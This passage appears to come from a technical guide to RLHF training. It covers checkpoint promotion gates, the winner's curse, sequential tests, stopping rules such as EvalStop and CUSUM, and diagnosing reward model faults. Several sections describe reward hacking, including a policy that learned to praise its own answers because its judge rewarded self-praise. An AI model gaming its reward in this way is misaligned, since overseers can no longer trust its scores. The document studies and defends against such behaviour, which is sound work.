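Low entropy blocks a candidate's promotion only when reward variance has also collapsed and held-out results have stopped changing, because a policy can become more certain while its held-out results are still improving.

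Setting the thresholds in advance also means choosing the measure in advance. In one of Verma's comparisons of training methods, one method had the highest validation accuracy at step 40, but another reached the highest training reward over 100 steps. A team that picked its measure after seeing these results could have declared either method the winner.

The gate has two weaknesses for choosing between checkpoints. It compares the candidate with the base model, so a candidate could pass every condition and still be worse than the incumbent. It also requires a gain larger than the variation between training runs. With a typical variation of five points, Verma calculates that showing a five-point gain takes 16 runs of each method, and a two-point gain takes about 99. That calculation is right for deciding whether a training method works, but a team choosing between two saved checkpoints needs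 more test items rather than more runs, because it will use one of those two models regardless of how another run might have turned out.

The table also comes from experience with programmed rewards on one or a few GPUs, not from runs against a learned reward model or from an experiment that compared gates. With a learned reward model, the held-out results would have to come from human ratings or another independent judge. None of the other rows would detect a policy that pads its answers.

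Verma also sets gates between stages of training. In a four-week plan for building a web agent, reinforcement learning starts only after preference training has raised the share of outputs that pass safety checks. The last gate requires one real request to run from start to finish on the serving system.

### The winner's curse

The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, because good luck helps a candidate come first. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If four candidates are equally good and their scores have independent errors of five points, the best will look about five points better than average, and with sixteen candidates, about nine.

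When candidates differ in true quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang give a formula for that part, assuming that true quality and errors both follow normal distributions and the test items are new. Suppose the candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of three points and each one's own measurement error has a standard deviation of four. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the best of four leads the average by about 5.2 points. True quality accounts for 9/25 of the variance, so 1.9 points of that lead are real and the other 3.3 are luck.

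Requiring a positive gain makes the bias worse when most candidates are harmful. If a change lowers quality by five points and the measurement error is also five points, it still appears to be an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, its measured gain averages 2.6 points, which is 7.6 points above its true effect.

Hu and Tang tested how much this matters over whole runs. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for classification tasks (TREC and Banking77) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each round produced up to four rewrites, and the system kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction on a small set of items, which stayed the same for all 20 rounds. The researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance, ran each setting eight times and measured true accuracy on 600 items never used for selection.

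| Task and model size | Final score too high by: 16 items | Final score too high by: 256 items | Real gain: 16 items | Real gain: 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 17.3 points | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points above true accuracy, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256 items. On Banking77, the score on the smaller set rose 12.5 points although true accuracy had not improved. Using 256 items also led to better final instructions on TREC, but the difference on GSM8K was within the margin of error, and the larger set required sixteen times as many evaluations.

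A separate audit set removes this bias. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 items not used for selection. For the 16-item runs, this reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7 and eliminated the average bias. The remaining error is still about as large as many of the gains, so a team that cares about smaller differences needs a few hundred audit items. The team also can't use the audit results to decide promotions, since selecting on them would bring the bias back.

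### Why stricter rules did not produce better runs

The stricter rules Hu and Tang tried did not beat "keep it if it scores better" over whole runs. One rule chose the best rewrite on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half. With 16 items, it finished 1.6 points below the simple rule on average, a difference that could be chance. A rule based on estimates from earlier runs finished 2.1 points below. On TREC, McNemar's test at the 5% level rarely accepted a rewrite with so few items, so it lost 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.

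Yet some of these rules did help with single decisions on new items. With 16 items, the average decision under the simple rule lowered accuracy by 0.47 points. The rule based on earlier runs did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted changes in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. It was no better at telling good changes from bad ones, as nearly 60% of the changes it accepted were still harmful.

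Reusing the items may explain why the advantage disappeared. An instruction that wins partly by luck keeps its inflated score as long as the items stay the same, and the next candidate has to beat that score, so the simple rule in effect becomes stricter. Hu and Tang's results are consistent with this, but they did not isolate the cause. In a small exploratory comparison, the simple rule accepted twice as many changes with new items every round, and the final gain fell from 21.3 points to 14.4.

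The arithmetic of the winner's curse applies to checkpoints too, since it depends only on choosing among noisy scores. The stricter rules may not fail here as they did in the rewriting experiment, where each round after a rejection started again from the old instruction. In reinforcement learning, training normally continues from the rejected checkpoint. If the policy improves by one point per checkpoint and the gate can only detect gains of at least three points, the gate will promote every third or fourth checkpoint, with little harm beyond the delay. In the rewriting experiment, the same gate could have rejected every improvement and left the system where it started.

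The quality of the candidates also differs. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction. Training against a sound reward model should produce mostly better checkpoints at first and mostly worse ones after overoptimization begins, so a suitable threshold for checkpoints depends on the stage of the run.

### Calculating a threshold

Hu and Tang derive a threshold that takes account of how good candidates usually are. Let m be the average true effect of a candidate, s the standard deviation of those true effects, and e the standard error of the measurement. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate of a candidate's true gain is a weighted average of its measured gain x and the usual effect m:

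estimated true gain = (s²x + e²m) / (s² + e²)

A precise measurement gives more weight to x, and a noisy one gives more weight to m. The estimate is positive when x exceeds

t = −m e²/s²

Suppose candidates lower quality by two points on average, so m = −2, with a spread of s = 3 points. If v is 0.16, a test with 256 items has a standard error of √(0.16/256) = 0.025, or 2.5 points. The threshold is then 2 × 6.25/9 ≈ 1.4 points. With 64 items, the standard error doubles to 5 points and the threshold rises to 5.6 points.

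| Items | Standard error | Threshold t | Gain needed to pass a 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 points | 22.2 points | 16.4 points |
| 64 | 5 | 5.6 | 8.2 |
| 256 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 1,024 | 1.25 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

The last column shows the gain a conventional one-sided test would require, 1.645 standard errors. With 64 items or more, this test is too strict for these candidates if the only aim is to raise average quality. With 16 items it is too lenient, because the measurement is so noisy that even a 16-point gain is more likely to be luck than improvement.

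If candidates neither help nor harm on average, m is zero, and the best rule is to promote whatever scores higher. Early in a healthy run, m may be positive, and the formula then allows promoting a candidate that scores slightly worse than the incumbent. After one version of their rule accepted changes that had scored worse, Hu and Tang also required a positive measured gain.

The formula treats losing a point as exactly as bad as failing to gain one. A team that considers wrong promotions more harmful can require an estimated true gain of at least c points. The threshold then becomes

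t = c(1 + e²/s²) − m e²/s²

For c = 1 and 256 items, the candidate needs a measured gain of 3.1 points instead of 1.4.

The hardest part is estimating m and s. If s were 1.5 points instead of 3, the threshold for 256 items would rise from 1.4 to 5.6 points, because the formula divides by s squared. Hu and Tang estimated both values from pilot runs that scored every candidate on 600 extra items. Estimates from the same model and task worked best, while estimates from another task worked no better than McNemar's test. A team training against a reward model would need earlier runs with many human ratings, ideally including runs that continued past the peak in true quality. The formula also assumes that measurement errors are independent, which is not strictly true when several candidates are compared with the same incumbent.

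### A test that engineers can stop at any time

Ratings often arrive gradually, and engineers will want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But if they run McNemar's test after every batch and stop at the first good result, an equally good candidate will pass more than 5% of the time.

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) uses a test that remains valid however often people check the results. It works like a series of bets on the candidate, starting with a wealth of 1 and ignoring items on which the checkpoints tie. Wealth grows by half when the candidate wins an item and falls by half when it loses. The candidate passes if wealth reaches 20 before the items run out.

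If the checkpoints are equally good, a win and a loss are equally likely, so wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.5 and stays the same on average. Nobody can make a fair game profitable on average by choosing when to stop. If wealth reached 20 more than 5% of the time, someone who always stopped there would end with more than 1 on average, which is impossible. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever passing. This result is called Ville's inequality.

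Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ = 25.6. Nine wins and one loss leave wealth at 19.2, just below the threshold, so a candidate with one loss needs ten wins. A candidate with ten losses needs 25 wins.

Shawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using another model to suggest changes to their instructions. In one experiment, the starting instructions contained a harmful sentence that a suggestion could remove. Keeping every change that scored better on 40 reused items resulted in about three changes per run, 30% to 42% of which did not help. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful sentence and needed about 18% fewer evaluations. But an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items did equally well, so the experiment supports careful testing more than PACE in particular.

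When no large improvement was available, the simple rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run and PACE accepted almost none. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy under the simple rule. Hu and Tang saw similar losses in their exploratory runs but not in the runs they had planned in advance.

These results can be reconciled with Hu and Tang's. Shawn's experiment contained one very large improvement, which a strict test could detect at once. On TREC, the gains came in several steps, and a strict test with 16 items missed most of them. When a milder harmful sentence was removed, PACE gained 14 points and the simple rule gained 18, which hints at the same problem.

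PACE's fixed bet is a serious drawback for comparing checkpoints. A loss reduces wealth by a larger factor than a win increases it, so in the long run wealth grows only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the differing items. The candidate with 40 wins and 25 losses, which passed McNemar's test, would end with a wealth of 0.33. It could pass only if enough of its wins came early. If a candidate truly wins 60% of the time, collecting more ratings will usually make its result worse.

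Rating errors add to the problem by pulling the candidate's share of wins towards 50%, just as they do with reward model accuracy. If a quarter of the ratings are wrong, wealth barely grows even when the candidate's response is better in 80% of the differing pairs.

A smaller bet fixes this. If each bet is a fifth of current wealth, wealth grows over time whenever the candidate wins more than 55% of the differing items, and a candidate that wins 60% typically passes after about 150 of them. However, a very good candidate then needs 17 straight wins to pass instead of eight. Engineers can choose any bet smaller than their current wealth without losing the 5% guarantee, provided they choose it before seeing the next result.

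The guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so a team that tests 20 candidates no better than the incumbent should expect up to one wrong promotion. A team that plans to test at most ten can require a wealth of 200 instead of 20, which keeps the chance of any wrong promotion in the run below 5%. Reaching 200 takes 14 straight wins with PACE's original bet. Shawn found that a different correction for repeated testing sometimes rejected the one real improvement.

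Hu and Tang point out that teams often break the guarantee by choosing the best of several candidates before testing it or by reusing the same items for later candidates. A team can avoid both problems by choosing the candidate on one set of prompts and testing it on new ones. If a test ends without a decision, the team can collect more ratings and continue from the current wealth, but it should not reset wealth to 1 and retest the same checkpoint.

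### Promoting a retrained reward model

A retrained reward model should pass a gate too, since every later update to the policy depends on it. The current reward model is the incumbent, and the items are labelled pairs of responses. The new model wins an item if it ranks the pair correctly and the old one does not. Shawn's test uses only wins and losses, so it applies unchanged, although nobody appears to have tried it on reward models.

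To be promoted, the new reward model must beat the old one by a set margin on the fresh pairs and lose no more than a set amount of accuracy on the anchor pairs. Suppose the two models disagree on 70 of 400 fresh pairs, and the new one is right on 45 of them. It is then five points more accurate than the old one on the current policy's responses, a gain of 2.4 standard errors. If it is also four points less accurate on the anchor pairs, a gate that allows a loss of two points would reject it. Rejecting it makes sense if the policy could drift back towards the older kinds of response, which the new model would score less accurately.

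Accuracy is not enough for promotion, because Razin and colleagues found that an accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly if its scores are too close together. The spread of scores also affects the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. If the new model's scores are twice as far apart, the same β restrains the policy only half as much. Engineers should rescale the new scores to match the old ones before training resumes.

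A more direct test is to train briefly with the new reward and evaluate the resulting policy. Wu, Zheng and Xiong (2026) did this in *LLM-ALSO*, using a simple game where several agents cooperate to collect food. The game rarely gave rewards, so language models proposed extra programmed rewards to guide the agents. For each proposal, the researchers trained a short branch from the current checkpoint and used the game's original reward to compare it with a branch that kept the existing rewards. They replaced the old reward with the new one only if the new reward's branch did better and the improvement was stable.

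For a learned reward model, people or an independent judge would have to compare the two branches, because each reward model would tend to give higher scores to the policy it had trained. The branches also need equal amounts of training, or the one trained longer may win for that reason alone. Even then, an exploit that takes hundreds of steps to spread may not show up in a short branch, so passing this test does not show that the new reward model will stay reliable for the rest of the run.

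## Rules for stopping a run

A single check of the canary set may have a 5% chance of a false alarm, but engineers repeat the check throughout a run. Twenty independent checks of a healthy policy have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. If each check tests five independent signals, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm is almost certain over those twenty checks. Engineers therefore have to limit false alarms over the whole run as well as at each check.

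One way to limit false alarms over repeated checks is to make each check stricter. If each of twenty checks has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 5%. But a check with enough examples to catch a five-point fall in accuracy 80% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate catches it only 37% of the time at 0.25%. Combining evidence from several checks is usually better, because a real fall is more likely to last than a chance one.

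There is little practical guidance on when to stop a run. Amazon Web Services' *Monitoring RFT training*, a guide to reinforcement fine-tuning on the company's cloud service, recommends stopping when the model reaches its target, rewards level off, validation performance gets worse or the budget runs out. Waiting for rewards to level off is unsafe with a learned reward model, and the guide doesn't specify how large a drop in validation performance should count. The service can't use validation data during training, so customers must run separate evaluation jobs.

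### Stopping after two falls in a row

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple rule for cloud services that train models for many customers. If the score falls at two evaluations in a row, a program halts the run, frees its GPUs and keeps the best checkpoint. The score has to come from a benchmark or another independent evaluation, because the proxy score might never fall.

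Zhang and colleagues tested EvalStop only in simulation. They trained no language models and used a formula to generate every evaluation score. Their main test simulated 200 jobs on 64 GPUs, repeated with five random seeds. About 80% of the jobs were RLHF runs. In 60% of those runs, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell, a pattern based on Gao and colleagues' curves. In the other 40%, the score rose until the end, apart from random noise. The simulator evaluated each RLHF run after every 15% of its planned length.

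In the table below, precision is the share of stopped runs that were overoptimizing, and recall is the share of overoptimizing runs that the rule stopped. The last column gives the share of healthy runs that the rule stopped.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two falls in a row (EvalStop) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop every RLHF run at 65% of its planned length | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
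| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The false alarm rates are a little misleading. A rule that stops every RLHF run also stops every healthy one, so its rate can be 64.5% only if the healthy jobs include other kinds of fine-tuning, which made up a fifth of the workload. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, EvalStop's rate would be about 2.3%, which is still very low. The loss-plateau rule would have stopped about 38% of both the healthy and the overoptimizing RLHF runs, so it did not distinguish between them. This is partly due to the simulation's design, in which the loss levelled off at the same point in both.

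EvalStop became less reliable as Zhang and colleagues added noise to the scores. For each noise level, the second column below shows how many human ratings would give a win rate near 50% the same amount of noise.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Equivalent number of ratings | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 280 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% |
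| 0.05 | 100 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.12 | 17 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

These results look good for such small samples, but the simulated scores fell by 0.10 to 0.30 after the peak. A real run may lose only a few points over the same period, and noise would then matter much more. Precision also depends on how common overoptimization is, and it dropped to 89.1% when only 20% of the RLHF runs overoptimized.

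EvalStop stopped 127 runs when it required one fall, 93 with two, 57 with three, 2 with four and none with five. Only about 96 runs were overoptimizing, so at least 30 or so of the 127 stops were mistakes. Requiring four or five falls stopped so few runs because evaluations were 15% of a run apart, which left room for only about three after the peak. A team that wants to require more falls therefore has to evaluate more often.

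EvalStop saved 24.1% of the planned computing time when evaluations came every 5% of a run, 9.9% when they came every 15%, and less than 1% when they came every 30%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent evaluation can save more computing time than it uses. This is plausible for automatic benchmarks, which took one to five minutes each in the simulation, but human ratings are much slower and more expensive. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how many false alarms the 5% interval caused. With more frequent evaluations, scores have more opportunities to fall by chance, and the true change between two evaluations is smaller.

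A bigger problem is that healthy runs in the simulation never stopped improving, whereas real quality often levels off for a while. If the true score is flat and the noise is independent, any three readings in a row have a one in six chance of being in descending order. EvalStop would then halt the run about half the time within six evaluations, and 77% of the time within ten. More precise evaluations would not help, because the rule counts any fall, however small.

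Stopping a run when quality plateaus does little harm if quality has peaked, but sometimes quality would have started rising again. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* studied this in the 1990s with real training runs, using ordinary supervised learning on small neural networks, where the danger is overfitting. In one run, validation error reached 16 separate low points before severe overfitting began around the 400th pass through the data, and the lowest came at pass 205.

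Prechelt compared 14 stopping rules on 1,296 runs, including rules that stopped training after a set number of successive rises in validation error, checked every five passes. Waiting for eight rises instead of two cut the final test error by about 3.5%, but training took about four times as long. The eight-rise rule matched the best result of any rule in 76% of runs, compared with 59% for the two-rise rule. Both rules kept the best weights from the run, so waiting too long wasted only computing time. The same trade-off should exist in RLHF, though nobody appears to have measured it there.

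### Adding up the shortfalls

EvalStop ignores how far the score has fallen, and a single small rise erases everything before it. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is an older method from industrial quality control that avoids both problems. It keeps a running total of how far the readings fall short of a baseline:

new total = max(0, old total + baseline − allowance − reading)

The allowance keeps small random dips from adding up, and the total never goes below zero. An alarm sounds when the total reaches a chosen level. Here are two invented sequences of reward model accuracy on fresh pairs, with a baseline of 0.75, an allowance of 0.025 and an alarm level of 0.06:

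| Check | Steady decline | CUSUM total | Sudden drop | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.005 | 0.70 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.040 | 0.70 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.085 | 0.70 | 0.075 |

In the steady decline, EvalStop halts the run at the second check, counting from the baseline, and CUSUM halts it at the fourth. EvalStop's earlier stop is based on a fall of only three points, which could easily be chance. In the sudden drop, CUSUM also triggers at the fourth check, but EvalStop never triggers because the accuracy falls once and then stays level. Exact ties like this are unusual, but a small random rise after the drop would have the same effect.

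*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of change-detection methods, explains the statistical basis for the allowance. In its general form, CUSUM adds, for each reading, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after the change to its probability before. If the readings are normally distributed with the same spread throughout, that logarithm is proportional to the baseline, minus half the expected fall, minus the reading. The allowance should therefore be half the fall that engineers want to catch, so an allowance of 0.025 suits a fall of five points.

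Choosing the alarm level means deciding how often to accept a false alarm. The usual measure is the average number of checks before one occurs in a healthy run. It depends heavily on the number of pairs in each check, as these approximate figures for a starting accuracy of 75% show:

| Pairs per check | Alarm level | Checks before a false alarm | Checks to catch a five-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
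| 100 | 0.06 | 23 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.135 | 200 | 6 |
| 500 | 0.026 | 200 | 1.7 |

With 100 pairs per check, the alarm level of 0.06 is too low for most purposes. Raising it to 0.135 makes false alarms about nine times rarer and adds only three checks to the delay. False alarms are equally rare in the last two rows, but small checks need about 600 labels to catch the fall, compared with about 830 for large ones. A team with 3,000 labels can therefore spread them over 30 checks. A check of 100 pairs is too small to reveal a five-point fall by itself, but CUSUM combines the results of successive checks.

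The survey by Xie and colleagues gives a strong theoretical reason to use CUSUM. Among rules with equally rare false alarms, a slightly modified version has the shortest average delay in detecting a change in the worst case. The proof assumes independent readings, a sudden change, and known distributions before and after it. A reward model's accuracy probably declines gradually, and nobody knows in advance how far, so CUSUM may not be the best rule for RLHF. It should still work reasonably well if the decline is at least as large as the one it was designed to detect.

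An error in the baseline is more worrying. If the engineers measured the starting accuracy as 75% when it was really 72.5%, the 2.5-point error uses up the whole allowance. With 100 pairs per check and the higher alarm level, false alarms would then come about every 18 checks instead of every 200. A baseline measured on 300 pairs is too high by at least 2.5 points about one time in six, so the first measurement should use more labels than the later ones.

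A fixed baseline also doesn't suit a score that should rise during training. If the policy's win rate against the starting model climbs from 50% to 70% and then slips to 60%, it never falls below the 50% baseline. Raters can instead compare the current policy with the incumbent. The natural baseline is then 50%, and the model they compare against improves with each promotion.

The betting test from PACE could also detect a fall in quality, and would keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% over the whole run. However, it would lose most of its bets while the policy was healthy, so it would have little wealth left when quality began to fall. CUSUM reacts faster because its total can't go below zero, but it will raise a false alarm if the run is long enough.

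Zhang and colleagues considered CUSUM but chose EvalStop, a simpler rule, because operators can easily understand "how many bad evals before we stop". They didn't compare the two, so their results are no evidence that EvalStop works better than CUSUM. A team with records of earlier runs could apply both rules to the old scores with almost no extra work.

### Stopping when the proxy gains slow down

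*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves that another stopping rule prevents overoptimization without measuring true quality during the run. The rule requires an upper limit on how much the proxy reward and the true reward can differ.

A policy can be described by a list of numbers that record how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. Its expected reward is the sum of these numbers, each weighted by the reward for that action in that situation. A reward function can therefore be drawn as an arrow pointing towards policies with higher expected reward. Let q be the angle between the arrows for the proxy and the true reward, after removing any part that no change of policy could affect. If q is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

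At first, training can move the policy straight along the proxy's arrow, which earns the most proxy reward per unit of movement. But no action can have a probability below zero, so the policy eventually reaches a boundary and has to turn. If it now moves at an angle f to the proxy's arrow, it gains only cos(f) times as much per unit of movement. In the worst case, the true reward's arrow points the other way from the turn, at an angle of f + q to the policy's path. True reward falls once that angle exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as cos(f) dropping below sin(q). The rule is therefore to stop as soon as

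proxy gain per unit of movement < sin(q) × maximum gain per unit of movement

For an angle of 10 degrees, training can continue until the gain has fallen to 17% of its maximum. The limit is 50% at 30 degrees and 87% at 60 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the gain per unit of movement only decreases, this stopping point gives the best guaranteed true reward of any point on the path. The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality, so implementations should follow its Corollary 1, which states the inequality correctly.

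The experiments used small artificial environments, such as grids with up to 14 squares on a side. True reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The stopping rule prevented every drop, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment. In the cases without a drop, stopping early could only lose reward. Losses varied widely between cases. In randomly generated environments, the mean loss was about 10%, but the median was only about 0.1%.

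Karwowski and colleagues could calculate q because they had created both rewards. For a language model, q is very hard to know because the situations include every text the model might have written so far, and the true reward for most of them is unknown. The angle also has to cover responses that the policy has not yet learned to write, where a reward model is most likely to be wrong.

Reward model accuracy gives a rough estimate of the angle. If differences in proxy and true reward between responses follow a joint normal distribution, the angle in degrees is 180 × (1 − accuracy). An accuracy of 75% then corresponds to 45 degrees, and training should stop when the gain falls to 71% of its maximum. This estimate differs from the angle in the proof because it gives common responses more weight than rare ones. It also doesn't reflect any exploit that is absent from the test pairs.

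Overestimating q only makes training stop too soon, but if q is underestimated, the policy may in the worst case lose as much true reward as it would without a stopping rule. The policy's movement is also hard to measure, since the proof uses straight-line distance between the lists of numbers. Engineers could substitute the square root of KL divergence and watch for slowing gains, but the proof would no longer apply. For now, the rule is more useful for explaining why slowing proxy gains are dangerous than for deciding when to stop training a language model.

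### Stopping at a fixed KL divergence

A KL cap stops the run when the policy reaches a chosen KL divergence from the starting model. It needs no labels and is naturally set at the predicted peak in true quality. In Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, that peak depends only on the ratio a/b. A ratio of 3 puts the peak at about 55 nats, but a 10% error in the ratio would move it to about 99 nats (at 3.3) or 30 nats (at 2.7).

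The damage from such an error is usually much smaller, because true quality changes little near its peak. If a team overestimates the ratio by x, the formula gives a policy at the cap e^x(1 − x) times the best possible improvement. An underestimate makes x negative. This table assumes the true ratio is 3:

| Estimated a/b | KL cap | Share of the best possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 7 nats | 74% |
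| 2.7 | 30 nats | 96% |
| 3.0 | 55 nats | 100% |
| 3.3 | 99 nats | 94% |
| 4.0 | 403 nats | 0% |

Overestimating the ratio by one loses the whole improvement, while underestimating it by one loses about a quarter, so a team that is unsure should set the cap below its best estimate. The formula could also be wrong. If true quality instead followed a parabola in the square root of KL divergence, as in Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n sampling, a 10% increase in the ratio would move a peak at 55 nats only to 66.

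Borrowing a KL budget from another project is riskier than estimating one. Aouad and colleagues derive a budget of about log(pM) nats, where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. But p is an idealized quantity that a team would have to guess, and a guess ten times too high makes the budget 2.3 nats too large. Evidence is mixed on whether a budget that works for one model works for another. Gao and colleagues found that two policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence, but *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) concludes that a workable budget depends on the model.

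Even a well-placed cap can miss an exploit that was fairly common in the starting model, so it is safest to use the cap as a backup to a rule that measures quality.

A limit on the number of training steps is simpler still, but it doesn't carry over to new settings any better. Deng and colleagues found that in their programming tasks, changing the learning rate alone could markedly shift when hacking began. The onset also varies between runs of the same recipe, so a limit set at the median would come too late for half of them. For this reason, they also predicted a more cautious limit, the step by which a fifth of runs would have started hacking. Their simulator predicted this step only slightly better than a forecast from five real runs of the same recipe.

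### Weighing late stops against needless ones

Stopping a run late can leave you with a much worse policy than the run had produced earlier. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories. The training signal came from a smaller or larger language model that chose the better of two stories. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, measured quality. One policy's rating from this judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the judge would prefer the policy at its peak to the one at step 460 about 85% of the time.

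By step 460, this policy also scored lower than one trained with an untuned version of the same judge, although its peak score had been higher. A team that compared only the final policies would have concluded that tuning the judge made the policy worse. The scores come from a learned judge, so human raters might not have seen such a large decline.

Late stopping does less harm if the best checkpoint still exists. Raychev and colleagues evaluated their policies every 10 steps, but in the training program they kept, the model's weights were saved only every 50. With that schedule, the weights of the best policy may never be saved. Engineers should save the weights at every evaluation and keep them at least until a later checkpoint proves better.

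If they do, and a promotion gate keeps bad checkpoints out of use, the cost of a late stop is mainly computing time and labels. Call this cost C for each check that passes after the peak, and let F be the cost of a needless stop. Suppose true quality typically peaks after 20 checks and then falls by five points. With 100 pairs per check, the two CUSUM alarm levels compare as follows:

| Alarm level | Chance of a needless stop before the peak | Average delay otherwise | Expected cost |
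|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 59% | 3 checks | 0.59F + 1.2C |
| 0.135 | 10% | 6 checks | 0.10F + 5.4C |

The higher level is cheaper if F is more than about 8.5 times C. For example, if training between checks costs $2,000, the lower level is cheaper when a false alarm only pauses the run for a $5,000 review. The higher level is much cheaper when a false alarm makes the team abandon a run worth $50,000. A team can use both, pausing to investigate at the lower level and ending the run only at the higher one.

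Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, describe a more general approach, which is to calculate the probability that quality has already fallen. Let p be that probability after the last check, and r the chance that a fall begins before the next one. Let L be how many times more likely the new reading is if quality has fallen than if it hasn't. The calculation first allows for a new fall and then takes account of the reading:

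p′ = p + (1 − p)r

new p = p′L / (p′L + 1 − p′)

With r = 5% and a possible fall from 75% to 70%, the readings from the sudden drop give these probabilities:

| Reading | Probability of a fall, 100 pairs per check | Probability of a fall, 500 pairs per check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3% | 0.2% |
| 0.70 | 14% | 60% |
| 0.70 | 30% | 98% |
| 0.70 | 49% | 99.9% |

The same readings justify stopping in one case but not the other. EvalStop doesn't account for sample size, so it can't distinguish the two cases. If r is constant throughout the run and the readings are independent, the best possible rule is to stop once p passes a fixed threshold.

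The costs set a minimum for that threshold. Waiting for one more check costs C if quality has already fallen, which has probability p. It avoids a needless stop if the fall begins in the meantime, which has probability (1 − p)r and is worth F. Stopping is therefore premature as long as

pC < (1 − p)rF

If a needless stop is as bad as 20 late checks and r is 5%, the team should continue until p is at least 50%. If it is as bad as 100 late checks, the team should continue until p is at least 83%. The best threshold is somewhat higher than these minimums, because the next reading also provides information. The hardest number to choose is r, which has to come from earlier runs. If quality in those runs usually peaked after about 20 checks, 5% is a reasonable starting value, but a new reward model or training recipe could make it badly wrong.

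## Halting, reverting and repairing the reward model

When an alarm sounds, engineers should pause the run and save its complete state before changing anything. A pause does little harm and is easy to undo, whereas an immediate revert may overwrite the evidence of what went wrong. They should then measure accuracy again on a new set of fresh pairs, because the pairs that set off an alarm usually exaggerate the fall, just as the winner's curse exaggerates gains. Five hundred new pairs give a margin of error of about four percentage points.

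### Finding the cause

A drop in accuracy on fresh pairs can come from the reward model, the policy or the people labelling the pairs. Other measures help to separate these causes:

| Anchor pairs | Accuracy on fresh pairs | Proxy score | Independent evaluation | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores unchanged | Down | Up | Flat or down | The policy exploits a fault in the reward model |
| Accuracy down after retraining | Steady | Up | Flat or down | The retrained reward model has forgotten older cases |
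| Scores unchanged | Down, and labellers agree less with one another | Flat | Flat or down | The policy has lost variety |
| Scores unchanged | Steady | Down | Down | A training fault, such as too high a learning rate |
| A frozen model's scores have changed | Any | Sudden jump | Steady | Broken scoring code |
| Labellers contradict the original labels | Down | Up | Steady, if other people judge it | The labelling has changed |

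Nobody appears to have tested a table like this on real runs, and two faults can occur together, so the table is best used to decide what to check next.

An exploit and a loss of variety are the hardest causes to tell apart, because both lower accuracy on fresh pairs. One test uses reference pairs, which compare the policy's current responses with the starting model's. If the reward model scores the current response higher in 85% of pairs but people prefer it in only 55%, the reward model is probably overrating something new in the responses. Wrong labels explain only part of that gap, since a true preference of 85% would still appear as about 68% if a quarter of the labels were wrong. If labelling errors could explain the whole gap, the responses may have become more alike. Retraining the reward model won't restore their variety, so the engineers should revert and try a lower learning rate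 or a stronger KL penalty.

A good score on an independent evaluation can also mislead. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, one policy learned to praise its own answers because its judge rewarded self-praise. It scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bias. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of responses, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favored some of the same habits.

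### Finding where the failure began

The failure usually begins well before the alarm. The last check at which the CUSUM total was zero is a rough first estimate of when it began. Engineers can then read responses from before and after that point, look for a pattern that distinguishes the two groups, and count how often it appears at each saved checkpoint.

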